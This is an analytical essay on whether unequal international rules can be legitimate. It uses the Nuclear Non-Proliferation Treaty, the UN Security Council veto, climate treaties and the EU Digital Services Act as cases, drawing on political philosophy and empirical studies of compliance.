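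On this approach, non-nuclear states could demand a large say in the NPT because it governs how they may defend themselves. India is not a party, but export controls connected with the treaty have affected it, so it would also be owed some consideration, though less than a party would.

### Fair agreement between states

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano makes fairness part of legitimacy itself. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), he starts from state consent because states are still the institutions that best hold power accountable to ordinary people. He then modifies this standard, arguing that the consenting governments should represent their people, that experts may have a limited role, and that states should negotiate as equals, without pressure from differences in wealth or military strength.

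His last modification limits the right to refuse. Some aims are morally mandatory for every state, including international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) allows a state to reject a particular agreement if it disagrees reasonably and in good faith about how to pursue such an aim, and offers a feasible alternative. It may not refuse on irrational or self-defeating grounds, or because it wants others to bear the whole burden. If it does, other states may pressure it to join, or perhaps even coerce it, when doing so is proportionate and prudent.

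India has a fair case under this test. It asked for tangible progress towards disarmament before it refused to sign the NPT, and one can reasonably think that a treaty without such progress would fail. Its nuclear tests in 1998 weaken the claim that it was pursuing the same aim by other means.

The five nuclear-weapon states face the same test when they reject the prohibition treaty. Nye's fear that a state that cheats could threaten a disarmed world is a reasonable ground for rejecting it, but Christiano would also expect the five to propose another workable way to achieve the treaty's aim. Refusing even to promise negotiations does not meet that condition.

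Christiano thinks fair negotiation requires states to have roughly equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to their population and major stakes. He admits that differences in wealth make this impossible for now. Open conferences and coalitions of poorer countries can reduce the imbalance, much as trade unions do for workers. Non-aligned states gained Article VI partly this way, although the two superpowers still controlled the drafting.

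Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, criticises Christiano's argument that agreements between states handle unequal stakes better than a world parliament could. Christiano's reason is that a state with much at stake can put more time and energy into negotiating. Lefkowitz replies that representatives in a parliament could do the same, and that effort matters less than who has the authority to make the rules. In his view, the advantage of agreements is that states may decide whether to join and on what terms. This advantage exists only if joining is morally optional and the bargaining is free and fair.

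Where states do have a duty to accept common rules, Lefkowitz doubts that their stakes differ much. The philosopher Laura Valentini argued that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate decisions than people in Britain. Lefkowitz answers that in the long run both have a significant and roughly equal interest in climate policy, even if they would choose different limits.

His argument presents defenders of the NPT with a difficult choice. If India has a duty to join because nuclear war threatens everyone, then everyone's stake is roughly equal, and it is hard to explain why five states should each be able to block an amendment. If joining is optional, unequal terms are easier to accept, but India did nothing wrong by staying out. Ford's argument from catastrophe points towards a duty to join, while the treaty's terms look more like those of an optional bargain.

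Lefkowitz himself suggests that law may still have some authority even when states made it unfairly, if they treat one another more justly by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment.

### Authority as a service

That idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Lefkowitz sets out Raz's two conditions:

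- A person would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it.
- The matter is one on which acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

A patient who follows her doctor's prescription usually meets both conditions, because she already has a reason to get well and the doctor knows better than she does how she can.

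A government already has reasons to avoid an arms race and to spare its neighbours the danger of a nuclear accident. In a crisis, its leaders may overestimate the benefits of a bomb and ignore the risks to others. If following the NPT corrects these errors, the treaty has authority over that government, whether or not earlier governments negotiated on fair terms.

On Raz's view, unequal rules are not a problem in themselves, just as it is not a problem for a doctor to give different patients different prescriptions. But the authority has to be justified for each party separately. The argument for binding a country to non-proliferation is strong for Ireland, which has no nuclear-armed enemy. It is weaker for a country that has no ally and faces a nuclear-armed aggressor, because a bomb might serve the reasons its government actually has. That government may also say that national survival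 is for it alone to decide. Nye's point about third parties counts against that claim, since the country's neighbours would share the risk.

Raz's test can also justify constraints on the five. Their leaders are as likely as anyone to underestimate the danger of their own weapons, so they might act better by following a treaty that set them a disarmament schedule. The NPT gives them very little guidance of this kind.

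States also need a way to tell whether a rule deserves to be followed. Lefkowitz points out that an equal vote gives citizens reason to believe that a law is a good-faith attempt to treat them equally, even when they dislike its content. When the makers of a rule exempt themselves, those it binds lack that kind of evidence. The rule may still be good advice, but they have reason to check it more carefully.

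The essay *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test misses what makes democratic authority legitimate. A well-informed dictator might give better instructions than an elected parliament, yet most people think the parliament has a right to rule that the dictator lacks. Defenders of Raz can reply that fair treatment is itself one of the reasons that apply to people. Scherz finds this plausible but says it leaves the theory underdetermined, because Raz does not specify which reasons count. For the NPT, the dispute over sovereign equality would then become a dispute about how much weight a government should give to its equal standing.

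### Special rights for great powers

Under the theories so far, a privilege for powerful states needs an unusual justification. Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), thought such privileges were a normal part of international order. He argued that because there is no world government, someone has to prevent general wars and contain local ones, and only great powers can. Other states recognise that these powers have special rights and duties.

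Bull thought great powers needed more than power to make their special role legitimate. They also had to manage their relations with one another, avoid disorderly conduct, and meet some of other states' demands for just change. The NPT explicitly states the privilege of the nuclear-weapon states. Bull thought it unwise for great powers to spell out their privileges too openly, because most states believe in equality and would resent it.

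The legal scholar Gerry Simpson, in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), calls arrangements of this kind "legalised hegemony", meaning that the law gives a few powerful states a higher status. He distinguishes several meanings of sovereign equality; for example, states can be equal before a court and still have an unequal say in making the law. This explains how the UN Charter can proclaim sovereign equality in one article and give five members special powers in another. Simpson's account is mainly descriptive and does not show that the hierarchy is justified.

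*The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions* (Choi 2021) offers some practical support for Bull. Choi compares the NPT, NATO and the Concert of Europe, a system of consultation among the great powers after 1815. He argues that the NPT survived the end of the Cold War because its rules mainly restrict minor powers. The Concert, which also tried to restrain great powers, collapsed in the Crimean War. A state that has grown stronger is likely to break rules that restrict it, and other states may be unable to stop it.

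Three cases are a small sample, and Choi counts an institution as effective if its members cooperate in good faith, even if they don't solve the problem. If he is right, an equal rule might be less durable than an unequal one. That would strengthen the NPT's case on comparative benefit, but durability would not give the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their position.

### The Security Council veto

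The UN Security Council veto gives five states a more direct power over others than the NPT does. Article 23 of the UN Charter gives permanent seats on the Council to the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Under Article 27, a non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions.

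Governments signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the Security Council's five permanent members were not chosen for their nuclear weapons. Their class is closed in much the same way as the NPT's class of nuclear-weapon states, because Article 108 gives every permanent member a veto over Charter amendments. In 1965 the UN increased the number of elected members from six to ten without changing the permanent five.

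Smaller countries, led by Australia, tried to limit the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The great powers made it clear that there would be no Charter without the veto. Part of their argument was that a Council that ordered military action against a great power could start a world war, and that great powers might leave an organisation that outvoted them. Smaller states therefore consented to a package they had little power to change, and the Charter contains no withdrawal clause like the NPT's Article X.

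The veto does well on comparative benefit if the realistic alternative in 1945 was a UN without the United States or the Soviet Union, but it does badly on integrity. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the Council now treats stopping large-scale human rights violations as one of its main goals, so it counts against the Council's legitimacy if its way of making decisions leaves it unable to stop them. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw its forces from Ukraine. Bull's argument does not support this veto, since Russia used a privilege meant to protect international order to shield its own invasion.

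UN members have since made the veto easier to contest. In April 2022, the General Assembly resolved to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter. The permanent member does not have to change its vote, but it faces a public discussion of its reasons. This partly meets Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public justification, but does nothing to meet their demand for revisable terms.

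The veto also affects how states enforce the NPT. The Security Council can punish a state that breaks its non-proliferation promises, but any of the five permanent members can block action against itself or an ally. Even if each privilege were defensible alone, together they let the same states keep nuclear weapons and decide who is punished for seeking them.

### Whether the line fits the purpose

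American constitutional lawyers have a more precise way to judge where a rule draws its line. The US Constitution promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws", but almost every law treats some people differently. The encyclopedia article *Equal Protection of the Laws* describes two extreme readings of this promise. One would let a state refuse to employ blue-eyed people as long as it refused all of them. The other would forbid any law from imposing any inequality, which would make legislation impossible.

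Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek offered a middle position in the *California Law Review* in 1949. They wrote that a reasonable classification treats alike all those who are similarly situated with respect to the law's purpose. The test compares the trait the law uses to sort people against the harm it aims to prevent. A ban on driving after age seventy, meant to prevent accidents, is over-inclusive because many older people drive safely, and under-inclusive because it misses dangerous young drivers.

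Almost no practical rule fits its purpose perfectly, so courts must decide how much error to accept. According to *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), they usually require a classification to be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose. Open Casebook's *Module 6* calls this the most deferential standard. Courts apply it to ordinary social and economic regulation but are much stricter about classifications by race.

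No court reviews treaties in this way, but the reasoning still applies. If the NPT's purpose is to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, its dividing line fitted the known facts of 1968 quite well, because the five nuclear-weapon states had already tested theirs. If the purpose is to prevent nuclear war, the line is badly under-inclusive, since it exempts the states most able to start one. The preamble supports the second reading, because it begins with the need to avert nuclear war and presents the spread of weapons as increasing that danger.

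A defender of unequal rules can argue that lawmakers may address one part of a problem at a time, as American courts often allow. This argument is stronger if there is a next step, which in nuclear non-proliferation is the promised disarmament.

The veto fits its purpose less well than its defenders suggest. If permanent members needed the strength to enforce peace, France and China were doubtful choices in 1945, when France had just emerged from occupation and China was still partly occupied. The fit has not improved since then, as India and Japan now have larger economies than France but no permanent seats.

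Anyone using the test has to state the rule's purpose without mentioning the line the rule draws. Otherwise every rule would pass. A rule that favours five named states, for example, would pass if its purpose were stated as favouring those states.

### Six questions for any unequal rule

Inequality alone does not make a rule illegitimate under any of these theories. Together, the theories raise six questions, whose importance varies from theory to theory.

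1. **Does the line track a relevant difference?** This is Tussman and tenBroek's question, and it needs asking again as facts change. A line can fit well when lawmakers draw it and badly thirty years later.
2. **Who carries the burden?** A rule that mainly restricts its authors deserves less suspicion than one that mainly restricts everyone else. What the burden takes away also matters, since a report to a regulator costs much less than a means of defence.
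3. **Can a party change class?** A route that exists on paper may be worthless if the favoured parties have to approve each newcomer.
4. **Is there a review or an end date?** The default matters more than the meeting. If a rule lapses unless the parties renew it, those who dislike it have bargaining power, but if it continues unless everyone agrees to change it, its beneficiaries can simply wait.
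5. **Did those bound have a say?** Christiano gives this question the most weight, while Raz could accept a rule that its subjects had no part in making. A fair answer has to consider what refusing would have cost them.
6. **Is the rule applied evenly?** The comparison should be between parties on the same side of the line. Pakistan's complaint about the exception for India is of this kind, and a government could accept it while defending the NPT's two classes.

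## Whether perceived unfairness weakens compliance

A treaty can be unfair and still work if the states it disadvantages keep obeying it. Tannenwald argues that grievances about the NPT make non-nuclear states less willing to support it. Conservative critics of arms control reply that governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds, so India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted the bomb even if the five nuclear-weapon states had faithfully carried out Article VI.

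The two sides often have different conduct in mind. A resentful government could build a bomb, leave the treaty, or stay in it and refuse new duties such as stricter inspections. Only building a bomb clearly breaks the treaty, since Article X allows a state to leave and refusing new duties doesn't breach existing ones. The best evidence that resentment matters concerns refusals of new duties, while studies of weapons programmes find little sign that it does.

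### How resentment could spread nuclear weapons

Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2013) examines the "linkage hypothesis", the claim that progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers increases other states' support for non-proliferation. It compares the arguments on each side and considers what evidence would test them. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his summary of the article for International Security, separates direct from indirect linkage. In direct linkage, what a nuclear power does with its arsenal prompts another state to seek nuclear weapons. In indirect linkage, a failure to disarm can make a non-nuclear state such as Brazil less willing to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it easier for another state to build a bomb, even if that state does not share Brazil's resentment.

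A direct link between disarmament and proliferation need not involve fairness. Indian leaders often cited China's bomb as a reason for their own. If China had disarmed, they might have felt safer and stopped their weapons program, even if none of them cared about equal treatment. So evidence that disarmament affects proliferation would not by itself show that unfairness does.

Knopf considers five factors that might connect the two: security calculations, bargaining within the treaty's institutions, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics and individual psychology. He thinks the strongest reason to expect a link combines norms with psychology. People who believe that someone has broken a bargain with them often react strongly, and may refuse to cooperate even when refusing harms them. Economists see this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and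 the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Many players reject a small share, although it would make them richer. A government might similarly refuse to help against a violator even when stopping the violator is in its interest.

Cecilia Albin, a political scientist who studies justice in negotiations, warns against assuming that findings from social psychology apply to states. A foreign ministry has longer to think than a player in a laboratory, and several officials usually have to agree on its decision. Knopf himself expects the effect of disarmament to be modest, because many other things influence governments.

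Some critics fear that American disarmament would instead weaken promises to defend allies and lead those allies to build their own bombs. A research project on such promises, led by Knopf, found that allies care less about the size of the American arsenal than about their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and the chance to be consulted.

### Building weapons

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested part of the linkage hypothesis with data from 1945 to 2011. He found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without them, or how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. The result held when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways and when he analysed parts of the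 data separately. He concludes that American nuclear policy explains little beyond what security, economic and political factors already explain.

This is good evidence that scrapping American warheads will not by itself dissuade other governments from building their own, but it is weaker evidence about fairness. Knopf and Tannenwald both think non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about whether the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons. The American stockpile fell from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 in 2011, yet the complaints continued.

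The data also offer few independent comparisons. Every other country faced the same American total in a given year, so the study has only 67 yearly totals, however many countries it includes. Those totals rose for two decades and then mostly fell, while empires broke up, the Cold War ended and nuclear technology spread. A moderate effect of disarmament would be hard to separate from the effects of these other changes. In their introduction to a collection of studies on nuclear postures, Gartzke and Kroenig noted that scholars had seldom examined how the policies of states or international institutions speed or slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

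The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked in 2016 whether membership of the NPT reduces weapons programmes. A simple comparison of members with non-members would mislead, because governments that don't want a bomb lose little by joining. South Africa, for instance, joined only after it had scrapped its weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used a statistical method that accounts for how states choose which treaties to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although wider changes in world politics since 1970 may explain part of the treaty's success.

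CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises two explanations for why governments comply with the treaty, neither of which requires anyone to think it is fair. The treaty gives governments information about one another's capabilities and intentions, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics also helps to keep governments to their promises.

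CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites thirteen quantitative studies with conflicting results and asks whether statistics can settle the question. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so classifying one or two cases differently can change a result. If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, resentment has not stopped the treaty from working. But every non-nuclear party has the same unequal status, so their study cannot show whether a fairer treaty would have worked better.

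Far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1960s expected. Scheinman (2021) attributes this to several causes, including widespread support for the norm against proliferation, cooperation between the major powers and American security guarantees. Bell (2023) emphasises America's military and economic power and its strength in civilian nuclear energy, which allowed Washington to change what other governments stood to gain or lose from a bomb. If Bell is right, some states may resent the rule but obey it because they would lose too much by breaking it. Their resentment would matter more if American power declined.

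According to Reif (2013), an American commission with prominent conservative members doubted in 2009 that unilateral American nuclear cuts would influence North Korea or Iran. But it also warned that other countries might show less nuclear restraint, or give less support to non-proliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps to rely less on their weapons. The two judgements are compatible, since the countries most determined to build a bomb are not the ones whose help is needed to stop them.

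### Leaving the treaty

When North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, it blamed American hostility and pressure from the IAEA, and it had already run a secret weapons programme. Its withdrawal is therefore a poor example of resentment at the five nuclear-weapon states' privileges. Other parties may have stayed because they fear the consequences of leaving, so the absence of further withdrawals is also weak evidence that they are content.

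A dissatisfied government can instead participate less in the treaty's meetings. The 2026 review conference, which failed mainly over Iran according to Chatham House, attracted smaller and less senior delegations than usual. In the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York worrying trends and remaining hopeful signs*, an observer notes that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. He describes a gradual disengagement but finds it understandable for countries with few diplomats. A foreign ministry may stay away because it resents the treaty, expects the meeting to fail, or has nobody to send, and in each case the country may still keep its promise not to build a bomb.

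### Refusing new duties

According to Tannenwald, Albin's study of the 1995 conference found that the parties had to address questions of equity to reach their final decisions, including the permanent extension of the treaty. But they could not agree on a declaration reviewing how the treaty had worked. Albin called disputes over progress on Article VI "the single most important explanation" for that failure. Jayantha Dhanapala, who presided over the conference, later wrote that non-proliferation had little hope in a world organised by "nuclear apartheid".

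A study of one conference can show what delegates demanded and which concessions ended a deadlock, but not what they would have done without those concessions. Arab governments wanted Israel to join the treaty partly because it had an advantage over them and partly because its weapons could destroy their cities. Reif finds it hard to believe that non-nuclear states would have accepted a permanent treaty if the nuclear powers had denied any duty to disarm, and he may be right, but nobody tested this.

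Stricter inspection is another example. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the IAEA. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access, including to places it has not declared as nuclear sites. Nuclear powers later wanted every non-nuclear party to accept it, but at one review conference they could not persuade non-aligned states to agree to stronger inspections. Brazil's delegate told a later meeting that states should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

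Tannenwald sees strong evidence here that governments refuse because the measures seem unfair, not because they think the measures would fail. She allows that security and economic interests may also matter. Those interests help explain why about 140 countries have accepted the Additional Protocol while Brazil has not, although the NPT gives all of them the same lower status. Brazil's complaint about fairness may be sincere, but it also has more to keep from inspectors than most countries do, because it has its own enrichment technology and plans a nuclear-powered submarine.

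Egypt provides stronger evidence. It has refused the Additional Protocol while Israel stays outside the NPT, and it has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention for the same reason, even though that convention binds all its members equally. A grievance about nuclear inequality has thus weakened a different treaty. But besides protesting, Egypt may also want to keep a possible counterweight to Israel's arsenal.

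According to War on the Rocks, supporters of the linkage hypothesis also expect disarmament to win votes for coercive measures against states that seek a bomb. Kroenig's finding on Security Council votes is evidence against this. But only fifteen countries vote in the Council at a time, and their diplomats usually bargain over a resolution before voting on it. Their reluctance may lead to weaker sanctions or no proposal at all, and a count of votes would not show either effect.

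### Pakistan and material for bombs

Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The treaty would be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so a single member can prevent negotiations from starting. Pakistan did so after the nuclear suppliers exempted India from their export rules in 2008. Tannenwald writes that this helped keep the conference from doing any meaningful work for several years.

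Pakistan complained of discrimination, and also that India's growing lead in bomb material would be "to the detriment of Pakistan's security interests". The military complaint has a technical basis, because if India can import uranium for its power stations, it can use more of its own for weapons. A ban on new production would then leave Pakistan permanently behind. Pakistan had already argued in the 1990s, years before the exemption, that a treaty should cover existing stocks.

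So the unequal treatment gave Pakistan both a grievance and a military reason to object. Offering Pakistan the same exemption would not have shown which mattered more, because Pakistan would have gained equal treatment and imported uranium together. Pakistan's case also shows that a state can obstruct the next treaty without breaking the existing one or even belonging to it.

### Other negotiations and surveys

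*Bargaining over Weapons* compares ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms-control negotiations to test whether talks that follow principles of procedural justice, such as giving each side a fair hearing, are more effective. The effect was strong in the bilateral talks, though about half of them accounted for most of it. It did not appear in the multilateral talks. The NPT is multilateral, so the study gives little support to the view that a fairer process would have made the treaty more effective.

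Results from outside arms control give more support to the idea that perceived unfairness weakens compliance. Druckman and Wagner report that peace agreements lasted longer when their terms followed principles of equality, and that people playing lawyers in a simulated building dispute reached better agreements when they considered the process fair. But parties to a peace agreement can often go back to fighting if they dislike its terms. Most non-nuclear states have no comparable threat, so the nuclear powers can ignore their complaints more safely.

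A survey experiment could isolate the effect of perceived unfairness by telling some people that a treaty binds every state and others that the same treaty exempts a few. *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) reports an experiment, but it tested the influence of cues from political elites and took place in NATO countries, where people have less reason than Egyptians or Brazilians to resent the nuclear order.

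### Equal treaties and their violations

If unequal duties were the main cause of cheating, states should cheat much less on treaties that ban a weapon for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the same prohibition to every party, but the Soviet Union broke it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The outside world learned the extent of the programme from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

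The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments responsible for administering it, so it could not complain that others had imposed an unfair rule on it. Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons program, on the lack of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections, objecting that inspectors could still miss hidden work and might expose commercial secrets. Those inspections would have covered all parties, so a government can resist intrusive checks even when it has no complaint about unequal treatment.

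The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same duties on all its members and has inspectors, but governments have still broken it. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons, and the other members suspended its rights in 2021. Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council, so the rules were not enforced equally. The United States has also accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

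These cases show that an equal rule does not prevent cheating by a government that expects a military advantage, but they do not rule out that equality affects compliance. The biological convention had no inspectors, Syria joined under threat of American attack, and chemical weapons are far less valuable than nuclear ones to a state that wants to deter invasion. A better comparison would need two treaties that cover similar weapons and have similar inspections and penalties but differ in whether they treat their parties equally, and no such pair exists.

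### Germany and Japan between the wars

Advocates of equal rules can point to two failures of unequal ones. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The treaty presented these limits as a first step towards limiting the armaments of all nations, much as Article VI of the NPT promises disarmament by the nuclear powers. When a world disarmament conference met in 1932, Germany demanded equality of rights. It stayed away that autumn until Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted its claim in principle in December, within a system that would provide security for all.

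Adolf Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. Germany left the conference and the League of Nations in October 1933, and openly rejected the military limits in 1935. Resentment of the Versailles treaty helped Hitler win support, so it may have contributed to the breakdown. But the German army had been secretly training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, before the demand of 1932. Hitler also wanted to conquer territory, and an army as large as France's would have made that easier.

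The German complaint probably had more effect on the states that were supposed to enforce the treaty. Many people in Britain had come to see its terms as unfair, and in June 1935 the British government agreed to let Germany build a navy up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. This resembles Knopf's indirect linkage, in which a belief that a rule is unfair weakens the will to enforce it. But Britain also wanted to avoid an expensive naval race.

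Japan voluntarily accepted an unequal limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In return, the treaty restricted new fortifications in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either rival to fight near Japan. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three navies, and when the others refused, it gave notice in December that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

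The ratio for battleships was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so it cannot by itself explain why Japan left when it did. In between, Japan seized Manchuria, announced its withdrawal from the League, and gave the armed forces more influence over its government. In March 1934 the American Congress authorised building the navy up to the full treaty limits, which made the ratio more threatening to Japan than it had been when the United States was building few ships. Historians can show from speeches and letters that Japanese officers felt insulted, but they cannot test whether an expanding Japan would have accepted any limit, even an equal one.

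Germany and Japan have since lived under another unequal rule, the NPT, which West Germany joined in 1975 and Japan in 1976, both as non-nuclear-weapon states. Both have had the industry to build a bomb, and neither has built one in fifty years, although some Japanese politicians have wanted to. In 2012 Shintaro Ishihara, a nationalist party leader, called for a study of what a Japanese nuclear arsenal would require and said that countries without one had an "overwhelmingly weak" voice in diplomacy. The restraint of Germany and Japan suggests that even strong states can tolerate unequal limits for a long time if they feel secure, but it does not prove that such limits are harmless, because both countries are now democracies under American protection.

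## When the strong object that only they are bound

Most complaints about the NPT come from governments that it bars from having nuclear weapons while five states keep theirs. In climate policy and digital regulation, the complaint of unfairness often comes from the powerful. The United States objected to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets for it and none for China, and American officials now object to European digital rules that mostly burden large American companies.

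### Why rich countries accepted heavier duties

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, all countries share a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead. Diplomats call this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities".

One argument for binding only developed countries is their past contribution to warming. Part of the carbon dioxide that countries emit stays in the air for centuries, so today's warming depends on everything they have emitted since they industrialised. By 1992 developed countries had emitted most of it. Critics reply that the people who burned coal in 1900 did not know it was harmful and are now dead. Defenders can answer that their descendants still enjoy the wealth that coal created.

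The other reason is ability to pay, which applies even if no one is at fault. Output per person in 1997 was about $800 in China and more than $31,000 in the United States, so the same cut in energy use would have meant much greater hardship for a Chinese family than for an American one.

The two reasons do not always apply to the same countries. In the 1990s Ukraine had a long history of burning coal but little money, while Singapore was rich but had emitted little in total. The convention used a list, Annex I, instead of a formula. The U.S. Senate described Annex I as covering the former Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, with the other 129 countries counted as developing. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither was added to Annex I.

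Under the Kyoto Protocol, the listed countries together were to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent and the United States 7 per cent, while Australia could emit 8 per cent more than in 1990.

### The Senate's conditions

Five months before governments concluded the protocol, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It was non-binding, and 65 senators had sponsored it, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). The resolution opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy,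 according to the summary in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

Developing countries could have met the first condition by promising to "limit" their emissions, for instance by letting them grow more slowly, so the Senate was not demanding equal cuts. But it did reject the approach governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995, which ruled out any new commitments for developing countries in that round.

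Byrd also told a Senate subcommittee, in testimony printed in the Congressional Record, that the treaty could hurt American industry while failing to deal with the threat to the global environment. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose the listed countries emit 65 of every 100 tonnes, roughly their share in 1990. A 5 per cent cut would save 3.25 tonnes, but emissions growth of a little over 9 per cent in the other countries would cancel it. Factories moving from listed to unlisted countries would make this worse. Defenders of Kyoto could reply that it was meant as a first step, and that poor countries would be unlikely to act before rich ones did.

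President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, objecting that it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* attributes the failure to ratify to Kyoto's violation of the resolution. That is plausible, but the resolution set conditions on both exemptions and economic harm, so we cannot tell from the vote how many senators would have accepted an expensive treaty that bound everyone. The European Union and Japan had the same grounds for complaint but ratified Kyoto.

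### How the list aged

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists who track emissions, estimates that China produced about 11 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 1990 and about 32 per cent in 2024. The American share fell from more than a fifth to about 13 per cent. China became the largest emitter in about 2006, before Kyoto's first target period began, and had no target under the protocol.

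China's output per person had also risen to about $13,000 by 2024, and it now emits more per person than the European Union does. It still emits much less per person than the United States, which has produced about a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide in history, against about 15 per cent for China. So the original reasons no longer justify asking nothing of China, though they still justify asking more of the United States.

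Malta and Cyprus asked to join the list after entering the European Union, but no large developing country followed. An exempt country had little reason to volunteer for a binding target, and the countries already on the list could not force it to accept one.

But they could refuse new targets for themselves. Canada left the protocol in 2011, and Japan and Russia declined targets for the second period, which began in 2013. The countries that accepted targets for that period produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions.

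The Paris Agreement of 2015 stopped using the list to decide who must have a target. Every country must now write and submit its own climate plan, and replace it every five years with a more ambitious one. Countries are legally bound to submit a plan but not to meet its targets. Developed countries still have heavier duties in some areas, such as helping poorer countries pay for climate action. In the final hours of the talks, American negotiators insisted that developed countries "should", rather than "shall", lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, because a new legal duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

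Byrd and Hagel had wanted developing countries to accept commitments alongside the United States. The Paris Agreement brought them in, but it removed the binding targets from developed countries. This made participation more equal but made everyone's promises easier to break. The American complaint continued. President Trump objected in 2017 that China could go on increasing its emissions for thirteen years, and the United States has since left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. A government that still objects when each country sets its own target is probably objecting mainly to the cost.

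### The line at 45 million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates websites and apps that publish material supplied by other people, including social networks and marketplaces. All of them have some duties, such as handling reports of illegal content. The European Commission designates platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as "very large online platforms".

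The extra duties are substantial. A very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service and may have to redesign it to reduce them, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025). It must also pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to some of its data, keep a public record of its advertisements, and offer users the option of recommendations that are not based on profiling. It pays the Commission a supervisory fee as well.

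Unlike the nuclear treaty's 1967 date, this threshold can change. The Commission must adjust it if the EU's population changes by 5 per cent or more, and must end a platform's designation after a full year below it. In 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, on this basis.

### Zalando and Amazon in court

Zalando, a fashion retailer based in Berlin, was the first company to challenge its designation before the EU's General Court. It sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the sales by other sellers count as a platform business. Zalando put the audience for those sellers' goods at about 30 million people, but the Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million users.

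The judges sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. Some products had the same page regardless of the seller, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as a size.

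Zalando also argued that it presented no systemic risk because it vetted its partners and their products. It added that companies were treated unequally because there was no clear and consistent method for deciding which ones qualified. The court rejected these arguments too, reasoning that marketplaces can help to sell dangerous or illegal goods, and that one with 45 million users can bring them to a significant part of the EU's population.

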